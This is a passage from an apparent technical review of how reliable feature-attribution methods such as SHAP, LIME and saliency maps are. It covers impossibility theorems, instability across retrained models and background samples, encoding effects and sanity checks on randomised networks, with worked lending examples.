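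This theorem is about how little one can infer from methods that meet its requirements, but later papers have misreported it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both. Sarpong and Commey take it to mean that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, so methods are bound to disagree.

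For ordinary use, the average case matters more than the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues consider curves of the form $ax^2 - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and explain the output at $x = 1$. At that point, the output rises with $x$ whenever $a$ is above 0.5. If the background has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75, the attribution is $0.25a - 1$, which is positive only when $a$ is above 4. The attribution therefore has the wrong sign when $a$ is between 0.5 and 4, which happens in about 31 per cent of draws.

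They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. For individual features, they asked whether raising the value would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They found the true answers by rerunning the network on nearby inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The networks were small, and the team explained only 20 inputs per dataset, but these results are better evidence about everyday attribution charts than the theorem is.

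People do draw the conclusions that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study that analyzed clinical trials and treated Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. A value near zero can also result from large effects that cancel out, as with the hour of the day in the bicycle-rental model.

The same questions are often easy to answer without an attribution. For a small enough change, the gradient is reliable. For larger ones, the lender can change the debt field and rerun the model, which is how it got the 24-point fall in the opening example. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs would detect that an output responds to a feature at all. Let $\delta$ be the range of changes to search, $\varepsilon$ the smallest response worth finding, and $L$ a known limit on how fast the output can change. Then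 $n$ random runs find the response with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never report one that does not exist. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five runs give a 92 per cent chance for one feature. Searching ten features jointly takes about 20,000 runs for a chance of just over 90 per cent, so rerunning works best for a narrow question.

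### Irrelevant features with the longest bars

An auditor may want to know which facts about an applicant were enough to produce the decision. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a strict logical answer to that question. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their present values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature from it breaks the guarantee. A feature is irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set.

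One of their examples can be recast as a lending model that decides whether to phone an applicant about missing paperwork. The model outputs 1 (phone) if exactly one of three documents is missing and the file contains a phone number, and 0 otherwise. One applicant has supplied all three documents and a phone number, so the output is 0. The three documents alone guarantee this output, and no smaller set does. The phone number is irrelevant because no document is missing.

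Huang and Marques-Silva treat all 16 possible files as equally likely. The averages that go into the phone number's Shapley value are these:

| Documents known to be present | Average output, phone number unknown | Average output, phone number known | Contribution of phone number |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| one | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

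The phone number's exact Shapley value is the average of the last column, about 0.17, and each document's value is about −0.12. The phone number therefore has the longest bar, even though it is irrelevant.

The 0.17 is correct because the calculation averages over files in general, and among those a phone number makes a call more likely. The value misleads only a reader who takes it as a reason for this applicant's result. It also depends on the background applicants. If all of them had given a phone number, the marginal Shapley value of giving one would be zero.

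*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had already reported failures of this kind. Huang and Marques-Silva proved that they also occur in larger models. For any number of features from four upwards, there is a yes-or-no model in which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value, ignoring signs. The construction adds a switch, like the phone number, to a function that is 0 at the chosen input and 1 at every input that differs from it in exactly one feature. In other constructions, a relevant feature has a Shapley value of exactly zero.

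The theorem gives little idea of how common it is for attributions to rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, because it proves only a minimum number of models for which this happens. With four features, the minimum is 1 out of 65,536 possible yes-or-no models. With ten features, it is about $2^{247}$ out of $2^{1024}$, which is a tiny share. Huang and Marques-Silva call their bounds loose and leave the true frequency as an open problem.

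One reply keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value function. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025) traces the failures entirely to the use of average outputs, and replaces the average with a test of whether the known features are sufficient for the prediction. In the paperwork example, a set passes only if it contains all three documents, so each document gets a third of the credit and the phone number gets none. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) makes it a general requirement that a feature score zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

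The new scores suit an auditor who wants to know which features guaranteed a refusal. They would not show the applicant how many points debt added to the risk, because a set of features either guarantees the decision or does not. They also share a weakness with marginal values. A set counts as sufficient only if it guarantees the decision for every combination of the other features, including combinations no real applicant could have.

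### Rankings across equally good models

If the lender retrains its model on the same data, the Rashomon effect can change the order of the bars without any loss of accuracy. Caraker and colleagues prove that this limits any ranking of features. They would like a ranking to be faithful, meaning that it follows the order of the attributions in whichever model it explains. They would like it to be stable, so that the same ranking applies to every model from the same training process. And they would like it to be complete, which here means that it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.)

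Suppose that training can produce two equally accurate models. In one, debt has a larger attribution than income. In the other, income has the larger attribution. The proof is short:

1. A complete ranking must put debt above income or income above debt. Say it puts debt first.
2. If the ranking is stable, debt also comes first for the model in which income has the larger attribution.
3. If the ranking is faithful, income must come first for that model, which is a contradiction.
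4. Starting with income first leads to the same contradiction with the other model.

One fixed ranking of features cannot match two models that rank a pair of features in opposite orders. This matters in practice only if such models exist. They do if the two features are interchangeable in the data and the model class treats them symmetrically. Swapping the roles of the two features in an accurate model then produces an equally accurate model with the opposite attributions.

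The ranking of two correlated features is random only if the features are also about equally important. Caraker and colleagues retrained models on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, where age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86. Age contributed about three times as much as length of credit history, and no correlated pair in the dataset had an unstable order. Their abstract is therefore too broad when it describes the ranking of any collinear pair as "a coin flip".

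They checked the core theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The theorem's only premise is that models with opposite orders exist. Several other results in the paper need further axioms about how training behaves. One such result is that in boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, the feature that gets ahead in training receives $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the attribution of its partner, where $\rho$ is their correlation. The derivation assumes a particular formula for how often the trees split on each feature, and that attributions are proportional to those counts.

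For a correlation of 0.95, the formula gives a ratio of 10.3, but Caraker and colleagues counted splits in trained models and found ratios between 1.3 and 2.6, depending on tree depth. The Lean proof shows only that the formula follows from the axioms, which may not hold for real trees. They treat these bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions, and a fitted correction brings the formula much closer to the measured ratios for trees with a single split.

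Conditional Shapley values sometimes avoid the conflict. In the earlier example of a copied feature, they gave both copies 0.25 in all three models, so retraining could not reverse the order. The theorem allows such ties. Caraker and colleagues argue that conditional values do not help in general when two features have equal effects. Their experiments do not settle this, because the experiments used the SHAP software's interventional mode, which does not compute true conditional values.

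### How often retraining changes the order

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They examined pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. A dataset counted as unstable if, for at least one pair, the less common order appeared in more than 10 per cent of the models (at least 3 of the 20). By this standard, 52 datasets, or 68 per cent, were unstable.

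The paper's introduction misstates this result as the most important feature changing in 68 per cent of datasets. The survey did not measure how often the top feature changes, and it would have counted a dataset as unstable even if only the fourteenth and fifteenth features had swapped places.

Caraker and colleagues call 68 per cent a lower bound, because a test with 20 models often misses a pair that is right at the threshold. Chance can also push the figure up. They calculate that a pair whose less common order has a true frequency of 5 per cent will cross the threshold 7.5 per cent of the time. A dataset with ten such pairs that varied independently would have a 54 per cent chance of counting as unstable. This may be one reason why 93 per cent of datasets with 20 or more features were unstable, compared with 35 per cent of smaller ones.

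A control experiment separated the effect of retraining from sampling error. It used a breast cancer dataset with 569 cases and 30 features, which form 435 pairs.

| What changed between charts | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|
| The model (20 neural networks) | 380 |
| The sample of 50 background rows (one network, 20 runs) | 47 |
| The sample of 200 background rows (one network, 20 runs) | 18 |

Retraining affected about eight times as many pairs of features as resampling 50 background rows. Two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped order between networks 40 per cent of the time but never when only the background changed, so more samples would not have made their order stable.

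The eight-to-one ratio comes from one small dataset, and the sampling test used a single network. Part of the instability in the paper's main experiments came from changing the split between training and test data along with the seed. When the team kept the split fixed for boosted trees, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102. Retraining still caused considerable instability, and *Signal or noise?* found a similar effect in neural networks that classify heart recordings. The networks all performed well, but attribution maps from different random seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52.

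For loans, the results depend heavily on the data. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 applications, deliberately including five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43 per cent of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal would have differed between models. The real Lending Club data had no unstable pairs of features. A lender would have to retrain its own model a few times to find out which case it resembles.

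A change of order can also be trivial. Across 50 boosted-tree models, the two tumour measurements had average importances of 0.940 and 0.901. Swapping two such similar values hardly changes a bar chart, but the ranking theorem covers only the order, whatever the size of the gap. A swap matters more in a letter that gives the applicant only the top reason.

### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up complete rankings. Their method, DASH, trains perhaps 25 models with different seeds, measures each feature's importance in each model by its mean absolute SHAP value, and averages the results. For every pair of features it also calculates

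$$Z = \frac{|\bar{D}|}{s/\sqrt{M}},$$

where $\bar{D}$ is the average difference in importance between the two features, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference across models, and $M$ is the number of models. If $Z$ is below 1.96, the features count as tied.

In simulated data with groups of correlated features, pairs within a group changed order 16 to 19 per cent of the time with single models and 3 to 4 per cent with averages of 25 models. Averages must include more models when features are closely matched. The two tumour measurements still changed order 30 per cent of the time with averages of 25, and by the paper's formula, reducing that to 5 per cent would take about 120 models. The paper reports no changes with averages of 50, but the team had trained only 50 models for this test, so there was probably no second average to compare with the first.

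A pair that passes the test has a reliable order on average, though not necessarily in any one model. With 25 models, a $Z$ of 1.96 means that the average difference is only 0.39 standard deviations. If the differences are normally distributed, the next model has about a 35 per cent chance of reversing the order. Caraker and colleagues call a ranking stable once it passes, but that word is too strong if the lender publishes a chart from a single model.

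The average describes what models trained in this way tend to rely on, which is useful to a scientist looking for predictors of disease or an auditor assessing a training process. A refused applicant, however, wants to know why one particular model refused the loan. If that model relied mostly on debt, a report that debt and income are tied does not explain the refusal, even if 24 other models would have relied on both equally. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns the whole set of good models, and that a fixed model with a fixed seed has a reproducible ranking.

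The lender could remove this mismatch by averaging the 25 models' predictions and basing its decisions on the average. Shapley's formula is linear in the model, so the average of the 25 signed Shapley values for each feature would be the exact Shapley value for the averaged score. DASH averages absolute values instead, so its output would still not be the explanation of that score.

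## Experiments that repeat an explanation of the same prediction

Rerunning the explanation software draws a new random sample, so an applicant's chart can change even if nobody retrains the model. In a common type of experiment, researchers hold a prediction fixed, change one factor that affects its explanation, and measure how much the attributions change. The factor may be the random sample, the way the data record a feature, a tiny detail of the input, or the model itself, as long as the new model makes the same prediction. These experiments add to proofs that charts can change by measuring how often they do.

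### Three measures of change

Suppose a lender explains one refusal three times and gets these attributions, in percentage points:

| Feature | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 8 | 6 | 16 |
| Income | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| History | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Savings | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Loan size | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The simplest measure is the distance between two runs, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each bar. Runs A and B are √18, or about 4.2, apart. Runs A and C are √86, or about 9.3, apart.

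Top-$k$ overlap uses only the features with the $k$ longest bars in each run. It is the number of features on both runs' top-$k$ lists divided by the number on at least one. The top three are debt, income and history in run A, and savings, history and debt in run B. Two of these four features are on both lists, so the overlap is 0.5. Runs A and C have the same top three, so their overlap is 1.

Spearman's rank correlation compares the whole order. If $\Delta_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s ranks in the two runs, and $d$ is the number of features, the correlation is

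$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \Delta_i^2}{d(d^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. From run A to run B, debt and income each drop two places, history rises one and savings rises three, so $\rho = 1 - 6 \times 18/120 = 0.1$. Between runs A and C, $\rho$ is 1.

Run C is further from run A than run B is, but its overlap and rank correlation with run A are perfect. A refusal letter that lists the top three reasons would differ between runs A and B but not between A and C, whereas an applicant who looks at the length of the bars would see the bar for debt double in run C. Distance also depends on scale. If all the bars were a tenth as long, runs A and B would be 0.42 apart, but their overlap and rank correlation would stay the same.

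The choice of stability measure can reverse a study's conclusion. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) retrained several models 20 times each to predict whether a shipment would go by air or by land and sea, and ranked 47 features by their average absolute SHAP value. Over the full ranking, a linear model was the most stable, with an average correlation of 0.92 between training runs, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for two kinds of tree ensemble. But the tree ensembles had the most stable top five features, with overlaps of 0.76 and 0.80. Most of the 47 features had little effect on the tree ensembles' predictions, so their order was mostly noise, which lowered the correlation over the full ranking. The overlap is the more relevant measure for someone who reads only the top few features.

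### Early reruns of LIME

LIME generates new artificial inputs on every run, so repeated runs can explain the same prediction differently. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), Zhang, Song and colleagues generated data with eight features and used a known decision tree to divide them into six regions. In each region, three features determined the label. They trained a random forest on these data, ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region, and recorded the three features it selected. The selected features varied between runs. In some regions, LIME also tended to select the features that separated the regions over those that determined the label locally. When the researchers sampled ten times closer to one of the points, LIME recovered the local features.

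The same team found little variation when it explained a random forest that imitated COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) also found that explanations largely agreed when it reran LIME ten times on each of 100 images. The rankings of the ten most important patches had an average agreement of 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Researchers now usually summarise repeated explanations of the same prediction by averaging the similarity between every pair of runs. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), for example, averages Spearman correlations. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) instead measures how clearly the attributions of two features remain separated across runs. This measure needs few runs, although with only five it seemed to overstate the separation on one dataset.

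### Rerunning SHAP with new background rows

The most informative rerun study of SHAP, by Hwang and colleagues, used four public datasets: German Credit (988 applicants), Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers), a diabetes dataset (392 patients) and a census dataset on income (45,960 people). They trained five types of model on each dataset: decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network. The main comparison used 100 background rows per explanation, and further tests used fewer or more. Model training and the explanation software had separate random seeds, so the team could redraw the background while keeping the model, or retrain the model while keeping the background seed. Five runs per person gave ten pairs to compare.

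The clearest results come from the FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables, with the trained model held fixed:

| Dataset | Pairs of runs with different leading features | People whose five runs did not all have the same leading feature | Runs in which the feature that led on average came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% | 67.7% | 70.2% |
| German Credit | 4.4% | 8.1% | about 96–97% |
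| Diabetes | 5.9% | 11.4% | about 96–97% |

If a borrower in Give Me Some Credit asked twice for the main reason, the two answers would differ more than 40% of the time, compared with less than 5% for an applicant in German Credit. The same software with the same number of background rows can therefore be reliable for naming the top reason on one dataset and close to useless on another.

Sampling error in the background explains the Give Me Some Credit result. That dataset has ten features, and the software used all 1,024 subsets of them, so only the background rows changed between runs. The set of the top three features differed in 49 per cent of pairs of runs with 100 background rows, but in only 19 per cent with 1,600. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) had already found that larger backgrounds gave more stable values and rankings, though it tested only one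 dataset and one model.

On the diabetes data, Hwang and colleagues could use the whole training set as background, and the differences almost disappeared. The differences persisted on German Credit, where the top three features for neural networks still differed in roughly 9 to 13 per cent of pairs under most sampling methods. The 16 features in that dataset have 65,536 subsets, of which the software sampled at most 1,024, and adding background rows cannot remove the error from sampling too few subsets.

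Better sampling did not solve the problem either. A method called Compress Then Explain picks 100 rows that represent the full dataset as closely as possible. It cut the rate of different leading features on Give Me Some Credit from 42.9 to 32.0 per cent, but did slightly worse than random rows on the two smaller datasets. The team also tried conditional Shapley values on the diabetes data, and these varied between runs too. The leading feature differed in 5 to 6 per cent of pairs, compared with 7 to 9 per cent for marginal values.

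A confident prediction does not guarantee a stable explanation either. For one German Credit applicant, the model gave a 94 per cent probability of bad credit risk. The five explanations of that prediction look like this:

| Feature | Attribution | Rank | Times in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
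| Loan amount | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

Existing credits ranked second in one run and eleventh in another. A lender who ran the software only once would not have seen this difference. But the researchers chose this applicant as an extreme case for illustration. The median applicant in the same dataset had three features that ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

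### Why distance hid the problem

The same explanations seemed almost perfectly stable when measured by distance. In the main comparison, the share of pairs that Hwang and colleagues counted as too far apart rounded to 0 per cent for every dataset and model.

One reason is that many bars have similar lengths. If two features have attributions of 0.021 and 0.019, a shift of 0.002 in each can swap their order, even though the distance between the two charts is less than 0.003. Hwang and colleagues consider this consistent with their results, but they did not measure the gaps between neighbouring bars in individual charts.

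The other reason is the threshold. To decide what counts as a large distance, the team imagined sharing out a total attribution of $T = 0.4$ at random among the $d$ features, and calculated how far apart two such random charts would typically be:

$$T\sqrt{\frac{2}{\kappa+1}\left(1-\frac{s^2}{m}-\frac{(1-s)^2}{d-m}\right)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of leading features, $s$ is their average share of the total, and a larger $\kappa$ means less randomness. The team tried a range of values for $s$ and $\kappa$ and took the lowest result as the threshold. With ten features, the threshold is about 0.125 (12.5 percentage points). Two charts could differ by much less than this and still show quite different reasons for a refusal.

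The threshold for the top three was far stricter in practice, because replacing a single feature exceeded it. The contrast between 0 per cent by distance and 49 per cent by top-three membership therefore comes partly from the difference between the thresholds. The 42.9 per cent figure does not depend on a threshold, since it counts how often the leading feature changed.

### Stable answers to a different question

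When the team replaced random background rows with 100 cluster centres, the explanations barely changed between runs. To see whether they were also close to the intended values, Hwang and colleagues computed a reference for each person with the entire training set as background. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, they then counted how often the top three features differed from the reference:

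| Background | Explanations whose top three differed from the reference |
|---|---|
| 100 random rows | 6% |
| 100 rows chosen by Compress Then Explain | 16% |
| 100 cluster centres | 89% |

The comparisons for neural networks are harder to interpret because the model's output differed between some of the sampled and reference runs. The tree did not have this problem.

Clustering can cause such errors when a model isn't linear, because the model's output for an average person can then differ from its average output for real people. Suppose a cluster contains one person who owes $10,000 and another who owes $30,000, and the model adds 30 points of risk to any debt above $25,000. The two people's average extra risk is 15 points, but the centre of their cluster, a debt of $20,000, gets no extra risk. Runs that find roughly the same clusters will repeat roughly the same error.

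### A change in how the data record age

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found that magnitudes changed a great deal while rankings hardly moved, the reverse of Hwang and colleagues' pattern. Patel trained a random forest to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, then kept the model fixed and made the age data coarser. With three bins of equal width, for example, everyone under 41 counted as about 29. Patel used KernelSHAP to explain the predictions for 120 people before and after the change, and also reran it on the unchanged data with new seeds to measure how much the age attribution varies by chance.

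| Age bins of equal width | Median change in the age attribution | Multiple of the rerun noise | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0215 | 59 | 0.979 |
| 5 | 0.0033 | 9 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 1.000 |

When each bin held the same number of people, the multiples were between 2.4 and 17. The median overlap of the top three features was 1.00 throughout. Standard model checks would not have revealed the changes in the attributions, because the predicted class changed for at most 5.8 per cent of people and overall accuracy hardly fell.

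Fifty-nine times the noise is only about 2 percentage points, because the noise was 0.036 percentage points. The noise figure also seems to cover only the sampling of feature subsets, with the same 40 background rows in every run. Hwang and colleagues instead redrew the background rows, which caused the instability they found on Give Me Some Credit.

Hwang and colleagues reran the explanation of an unchanged input, whereas Patel coarsened age. Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, this is equivalent to explaining a person of a different age against background people of different ages. If the model receives 29 instead of 40, the attribution for age should change. As Patel notes, the result is therefore not evidence of random error.

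Coarsening one feature also limits how far the ranking can move. If one of twelve features moves two places and the others keep their order, the rank correlation is still 0.979, the lowest median Patel reports. By contrast, Hwang and colleagues' new background rows could shift all the bars at once. The two studies also used different thresholds. Patel counted any change larger than the rerun noise, while a change of 0.0215 in one bar would fall far below the distance that Hwang and colleagues treated as large.

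The choice of encoding can sometimes change the ranking of features as well. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives an example in which sorting age into 12 bins cut its attribution from 0.99 to 0.37 and moved it from first to fifth place. This is compatible with Patel's medians, which don't rule out large changes for a minority of people. People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, for instance by choosing an encoding that makes a protected feature look unimportant.

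Coarser ages changed LIME's explanations less than SHAP's, but LIME's varied more between runs. Grouping ages into five or ten bins changed LIME's age coefficient no more than rerunning it on unchanged data did. Without those reruns, Patel could easily have mistaken the noise for an effect of the bins.

### Different models that make the same prediction

Whether retraining or resampling changes a chart more depends on the data. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining usually changed the chart more on their two smaller datasets, and resampling the background rows changed it more on the two larger ones. This fits the earlier control experiment on a small breast cancer dataset, in which retraining had a much larger effect than resampling.

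A lender may also switch to another kind of model. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets. The study compared the SHAP rankings of every pair of models, using only the cases (about 68 per cent) for which all five models predicted the same class. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4 per cent of 93,510 comparisons, and at least one of the top three features differed in 76.8 per cent of pairs.

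On the income data, for example, a boosted-tree model and a logistic regression predicted the same class for the same person. The boosted-tree model relied mainly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would find sex near the top of only the logistic regression's chart.

A second experiment added neural networks:

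| Models compared | Mean rank correlation | Pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |

The explanations of different linear models mostly agree, as do those of different tree models. But the explanations of two neural networks disagree almost as often as those of a linear model and a tree. Thackshanaramana suggests that training can lead networks with different random starting points to different solutions that predict equally well. The title's claim that the class of model determines the explanation is therefore too strong for neural networks.

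There is a good reason for trees and linear models to differ. A tree can learn that heavy debt is worse when income is low, whereas a linear model without extra terms can only add a fixed amount for each. But three features of the study probably exaggerate how much of the disagreement is due to the class of model:

- The models agreed on the class, not on the score. One model may put the risk at 51 per cent and another at 99 per cent, and SHAP divides up the score.
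- The study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, and these can estimate different quantities. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for all models on five of the datasets, the gap in average correlation between tree–tree and tree–linear pairs was 0.078, compared with 0.261 in the main study. LIME's own straight-line fits may account for some of that reduction.
- To rule out retraining as a cause, the study compared boosted-tree models that differed only in their random seed, and found a perfect correlation of 1.000. With default settings, the program it used, XGBoost, does no random sampling of rows or features, so the seed probably changed nothing and the models were identical. Caraker and colleagues trained each tree on a random 80 per cent of the rows, and the order of some feature pairs still changed with the seed when the training and test data stayed fixed.

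The freight study doesn't have the problem of mixed algorithms, because Balfaqih and Arief used KernelSHAP for all six models. The models' average accuracies were within four percentage points of each other, but the average overlap between two models' top five features was only 0.44, and for one pair it was 0.11.

### Small changes to the input

Some researchers keep the model and change the input so slightly that the prediction hardly moves. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, introduced a measure that later studies still use. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of attributions for input $x$, it is

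$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le \epsilon} \frac{\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert},$$

the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input, among all inputs within a small distance $\epsilon$. In one of their examples, an image classifier gave a photograph of a bull mastiff a probability of 0.7308. They altered the pixels so slightly that a person could barely see the difference, and the probability became 0.7307, but the saliency map changed drastically. On handwritten digits, small changes affected all the methods they tested, and LIME most of all.

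The measure searches for the worst nearby case, so these results are little evidence of how much a typical small change matters. For LIME and KernelSHAP, the measure can also reflect sampling error. Two runs with different seeds would give different attributions even for the same input, and dividing by a tiny change in the input magnifies that difference.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola asked whether an explanation should be more stable than the model it explains, and thought the answer depended on the explanation's purpose. An engineer debugging a model wants to see every erratic response, but a scientist trying to understand a disease needs the features that matter consistently. Later work supports the idea that some of the instability comes from the model. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) showed that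 models whose outputs change smoothly tend to have more stable explanations.

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, found that SHAP explanations were mostly less stable where the classes overlap and the right answer is ambiguous. The correlation between ambiguity and instability was positive on all ten datasets with one measure of ambiguity, from 0.14 to 0.56, but negative on three with another.

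A correct explanation sometimes has to change abruptly between similar inputs. *ExSum* (2022) describes a decision tree that splits first on whether a feature is above or below 3. Inputs of 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, where the tree may use entirely different features. An explanation method that gave both inputs the same explanation would be stable but misdescribe the model.

### What agreement between runs can establish

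If the model, the input and the intended background population stay the same, two runs of SHAP estimate the same Shapley values. If the runs rank different features first, at least one ranking is wrong. Rerunning SHAP can therefore prove that a chart is unreliable even when the correct values are unknown. This reasoning doesn't apply to retrained models, because each chart may be correct for its own model.

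Software can also keep sampling until chance is unlikely to explain the order of the top features. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) provides procedures that do this for an error rate the user chooses. A reliable ranking of the software's estimates doesn't guarantee that those estimates are relevant to the applicant's question.

Agreement between repeated explanations is much weaker evidence than disagreement. Patel notes that a method that returned the same numbers for every input would be perfectly stable. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless called their COMPAS explanations trustworthy, partly because LIME kept selecting the same features, including race and age. That consistency makes it unlikely that the selection was an accident of sampling, but it does not show that the random forest relied on those features near the defendants in question, because a sampling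 width too large for the case would produce the same selection on every run.

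## Tests on untrained models and on data with known answers

An explanation can be the same on every run without depending on anything the model learned. To check for this dependence, researchers apply the same explanation method to a control, a network with random weights that has learned nothing. If the resulting explanation looks just as convincing, then a convincing appearance is not evidence that the method captures what a model learned in training.

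A control can expose an explanation method that ignores the model, but it can't show that the method's scores are right. To check the scores, researchers build models or datasets in which they decide in advance which features matter.

### Random weights and random labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests of saliency maps for image classifiers. In one, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and recomputed the saliency map at each stage. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels right. This network had memorised arbitrary labels, so its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change a great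 deal in both tests.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | measures how the score responds to tiny changes in each pixel | passed |
| GradCAM | finds the regions that matter in the last convolutional layer | passed |
| Guided Backprop | computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back | failed |
| Guided GradCAM | multiplies GradCAM by Guided Backprop | failed |
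| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | multiply a gradient by the input, or by its distance from a baseline | depended on whether the comparison kept plus and minus signs |

Guided Backprop produces sharp, attractive maps that hardly changed even when every weight was random. The maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sudden changes in brightness without using a trained model. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in such a map may conclude that the network recognised the bird, even though the outline was already in the photograph.

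The mixed result for integrated gradients and gradient × input comes from the multiplication. Take an invented image with four pixels, two of them black:

| Brightness | Trained gradient | Product | Random gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3 | −0.4 | −4 |

Both products rank the pixels in the same order when signs are ignored, so the rank correlation is 1. When signs are kept, the brightest pixel drops from first to last, and the correlation is −0.33. Adebayo and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. The unsigned maps still showed the bird after several stages of randomisation, but the signed correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also traced the similarity to this multiplication in *Investigating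 sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, and found that conclusions about images do not carry over directly to text.

Something similar can happen with loan applications, because a marginal Shapley value in a linear model also multiplies a coefficient by the feature's distance from the average. Suppose an applicant's debt is four standard deviations above average and their income is half a standard deviation from average. If the coefficients for the two standardised features are drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero, debt gets the longer bar 92 per cent of the time. A long bar may therefore reflect how unusual the applicant is more than anything the model learned.

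### Failing or passing for the wrong reason

A faithful method can fail these tests if the images are too simple. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the example of handwritten digits on an empty background. An untrained network may respond mainly to the digit because the picture contains nothing else, and a trained network should respond to it too. Correct maps of both networks would then look alike.

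Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the maps from trained and untrained networks ought to differ. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. After training, plain gradients and Guided Backprop both highlighted the espresso alone, whereas the maps of an untrained network highlighted both photographs. Yona and Greenfeld judged these maps by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned about, but a clear counterexample is enough to show that Guided Backprop doesn't always ignore training. For ordinary photographs, a user still could not tell from a Guided Backprop map whether the network had learned anything.

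Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a fault in how the test compares maps. A common measure of similarity between images, SSIM, multiplies two scores for each patch. One compares the patch's average value in maps $A$ and $B$. The other compares the pattern within the patch:

$$\frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{c + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)},$$

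where $c$ is a constant. If a method returns pure noise, the covariance is about zero, and so is this fraction when $c$ is small. In this test a low similarity counts as success, so noise gets nearly the best possible mark. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason why they passed.

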